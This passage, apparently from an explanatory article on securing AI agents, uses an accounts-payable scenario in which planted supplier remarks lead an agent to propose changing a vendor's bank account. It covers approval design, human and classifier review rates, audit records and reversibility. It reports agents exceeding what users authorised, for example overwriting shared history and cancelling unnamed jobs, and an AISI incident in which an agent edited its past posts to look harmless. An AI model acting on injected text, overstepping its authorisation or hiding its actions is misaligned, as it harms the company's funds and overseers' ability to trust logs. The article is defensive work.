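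The name identifies only whose session produced the message. In an attack like SalesBleed, that would be an innocent sales employee who had asked about a lead. Salesforce says an agent in Slack recognizes a user solely through a mapping from their Slack account to their Salesforce account, so the name is only as reliable as that mapping.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the remarks on invoice 4417 have again led the agent to propose `update_vendor_bank`. A poor approval request might look like this:

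```
The agent needs to update vendor details
to complete your request.

[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
```

The clerk did make a request, and updating vendor details sounds like part of it. Nothing here would let them notice the attack. A better request for the same call, with invented details, would be:

```
Replace the bank account of vendor 208?

                  On file now       After the change
Bank account      7730 1482 05      2291 6640 17
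In use since      March 2021        new

New value from    remarks on invoice 4417 (supplier's text)
On behalf of      D. Keller, accounts payable
Keller's request  "Pay invoice 4417"
Next payment      1,840 euros, invoice 4417

[ Reject ]   [ Hold and call the supplier ]   [ Approve ]
```

Keller can now see that they asked for a payment and that the agent is trying to change an account because of something the supplier wrote. Keller also needs to see the old account number, because a new one on its own looks like any other. The request has to show the full number, since an attacker may be able to open an account whose last digits match.

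Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the call and the records, because a misled model might write a reassuring summary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* offers some evidence for this from an automated approver. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether riskier calls by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain planted text. When Anthropic added both to the classifier's input, it did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted.

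As a result, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job number in a query or made it up. An approver in accounts payable needs to know where the number came from, so the software has to show its source, using a provenance record like those described in the previous section.

The host must then run the call with exactly the values that the person approved. If the agent changes the account number, or someone else edits the vendor record before the call runs, the approval should lapse.

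Even a good approval request can't expose a convincing forgery. If Keller receives a forged letter and asks the agent to enter the new account from it, all the details in the approval request will match. To catch the forgery, someone has to call the supplier at a phone number that was on file before the letter arrived.

### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts (the company's earlier article gave 93 per cent). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command.

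Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| auto mode's classifier, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

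The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so the two together would have caught 943. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want them. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and an accountant who answers for the company's money may read more carefully than they did. But a reviewer who misses 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands would have to do far better to be a good defence.

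Many users don't want the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it does make mistakes. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user had authorized. In most of the missed cases, it recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

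### Does approval defeat the purpose of automation?

If a clerk has to approve every call, the agent saves little work, as Costello conceded to AdExchanger. The usual solution is to require approval only for irreversible or high-value calls. Claude Code makes a similar distinction in auto mode. It reads files and edits those inside the project without a check, partly because developers can review the edits through version control. Shell commands and calls to outside services go to the classifier.

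The reply is right about where to spend attention, but the experiment suggests that asking less often isn't enough, because the testers let five out of six dangerous commands through even early in a session. A company also has to make the few remaining requests easier to judge.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Reviewing a type of call is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

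where *p* is the share of calls with a harmful value, *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss the company couldn't recover, and *c* the cost of one review. Say that one payment in 10,000 is harmful and a review costs one euro of a clerk's time. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, a review pays for itself only if the loss exceeds about 73,500 euros. If better requests raised the catch rate to 80 per cent, the threshold would fall to 12,500 euros.

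Bank account changes are a more obvious target for fraud. If one in 100 is harmful, then at the higher catch rate, reviewing them saves money when a harmful change would lose more than 125 euros, so the department should review all of them.

A company can turn this into a rule for sorting calls:

1. If the company can fully restore the earlier state, and nobody will have seen or relied on the result by then, the call runs at once and the host records it.
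2. If the company can reverse the call only for a limited time, the call waits for part of that time before it takes effect. Above a set value, it also needs approval.
3. If the company can't reverse the call, a person approves it unless the greatest possible loss is small.
4. If the company would never accept the loss, the software refuses the call and offers no approve button.

Anthropic's "hard denies" resemble the last step. The classifier should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

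The value of a call means the most it could cost, which may differ from the amount in its parameters. `update_vendor_bank` contains no amount, but it can redirect every later payment to that supplier. The same goes for seemingly harmless calls:

| Call | What could go wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `get_vendor`, without bank details | the clerk sees the wrong supplier's status | run and record |
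| `update_vendor_phone` | an attacker answers the next call to "the supplier" | run, but use the old number to confirm bank changes |
| `create_payment` for 1,840 euros | the company loses up to 1,840 euros | release the next working day |
| `create_payment` for 60,000 euros | the company loses up to 60,000 euros | approval and delayed release |
| `update_vendor_bank` | an attacker receives every later payment | approval by a second person, after a call to the supplier |
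| an email of customer data to an unknown address | the company can't get the data back | refuse |

The host also has to add up small payments, as with the daily limits discussed earlier, or an agent could keep making payments that are each below the approval threshold.

### What an audit record must contain

If a supplier complains in May that it never received its money, an investigator has to find out why. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. They describe a call by the chain of parties behind it, the operation, its target and parameters, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where its contents came from. The investigator also needs to know the policy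 decision and what happened next.

For the changed bank account, a usable record would be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| requester | D. Keller's verified login and the words "Pay invoice 4417" |
| delegation | which agents acted for Keller, with what permissions and until when |
| parameters | `update_vendor_bank` with 208 and 2291 6640 17, and the time |
| sources | vendor number from the invoice record, new account from its remarks |
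| policy decision | the rule and its version, the approver, and the request exactly as the approver saw it |
| result | 7730 1482 05 replaced, then 1,840 euros paid to the new account |

Without the sources, the record would show only that Keller's agent changed an account and Keller approved it. Keller could look like a thief when they had only overlooked a remark. The sources also let the investigator search for other calls that used values from the same supplier's text. The record should also include refused calls, because a series of refusals may be the earliest sign of an attack.

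ServiceNow keeps separate tables for an agent's plans, tasks, messages and tool runs, and links tool runs to their plans, so an investigator can trace a tool run back to its plan. However, its descriptions of these tables don't mention the source of each parameter value or the policy decision behind a call. Records of tool runs also expire after 13 months, possibly before an auditor has finished with the accounts, so companies may need to copy them elsewhere.

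The company should keep the copy in a store where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless, and an agent with write access to its log could alter it in the same way. The log will contain bank details and other confidential data, so the company also has to limit who can read it.

### Making calls reversible

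With a staged change, `update_vendor_bank` stores the new account number beside the old one as a proposal, and the ERP system uses it only after someone has confirmed it. Until then, the system can hold the supplier's payments or send them to the old account. Waiting for confirmation delays a real change of banks by a few days, but the company loses nothing if the remark was false.

Delayed release works the same way for money. The agent's call creates a payment order, but a separate process sends it to the bank the next working day. Until then, staff can cancel it in the ERP system. Once the bank has sent the money, the company can only ask for it back, and an instant transfer reaches the other account within seconds.

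Neither delay helps unless someone checks the changes or payments before it ends. The department could use each supplier's old email address to notify it of any change, or have a clerk check a daily list of payments to recently changed accounts. The department should count the delay in working days, because a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening.

Soft deletion hides a record and keeps it until a later date. The agent's account must not be able to erase the hidden copy or make that date earlier. Soft deletion also has to cover every route to the data, including the API that Railway had left out.

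Backups cover deletions that soft deletion misses, such as those made by a command run inside the database. They need a separate account whose credentials the agent can't read, or an agent that deletes the database may delete the backups too. Companies should also practise restoring their backups and check how recent they are, because PocketOS had to go back to one that was three months old.

Backups aren't well suited to undoing parameter abuse, though. Restoring a whole database to correct one account number would erase every other change made since the backup. If the false number was entered before the backup, the backup contains it too. A history of each field, with the old value and the time of the change, lets the company correct just that field.

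It also helps to limit how many changes an agent can make before someone notices. By default, ServiceNow aborts further runs if an agent repeats essentially the same update to a record five times within 15 minutes. Its kill switch, which monitors for runaway behaviour across many records, only warns by default, and a company has to change the setting to make it intervene.

Correcting the records may leave planted text in the agent's memory. ServiceNow's agents keep memories of past interactions by default and use them in later ones. Planted text in a memory could mislead the agent again even after staff have deleted the original ticket, so staff need to check the memories as well.

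### What nobody can undo

A company can't take back data that an outsider has read. In an attack like SalesBleed, a copy of the customer data would be on the attacker's server before anyone could react. The company can replace a leaked password or token and warn the people affected, but it can't make a customer's medical history or the size of a deal secret again.

Restoring the database corrects the company's records, but it doesn't undo what people have already done in response to messages, recover money that an attacker has withdrawn, or bring back goods shipped because of a false record.

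A change that looks easy to reverse can also disclose data. In Costello's experiment, an administrator could have restored the ticket's old description in a minute, but the attacker could read the protected data as soon as the agent saved it. Before a company lets an agent write to a field without approval, it has to check who can read the field as well as whether it can restore the old value.
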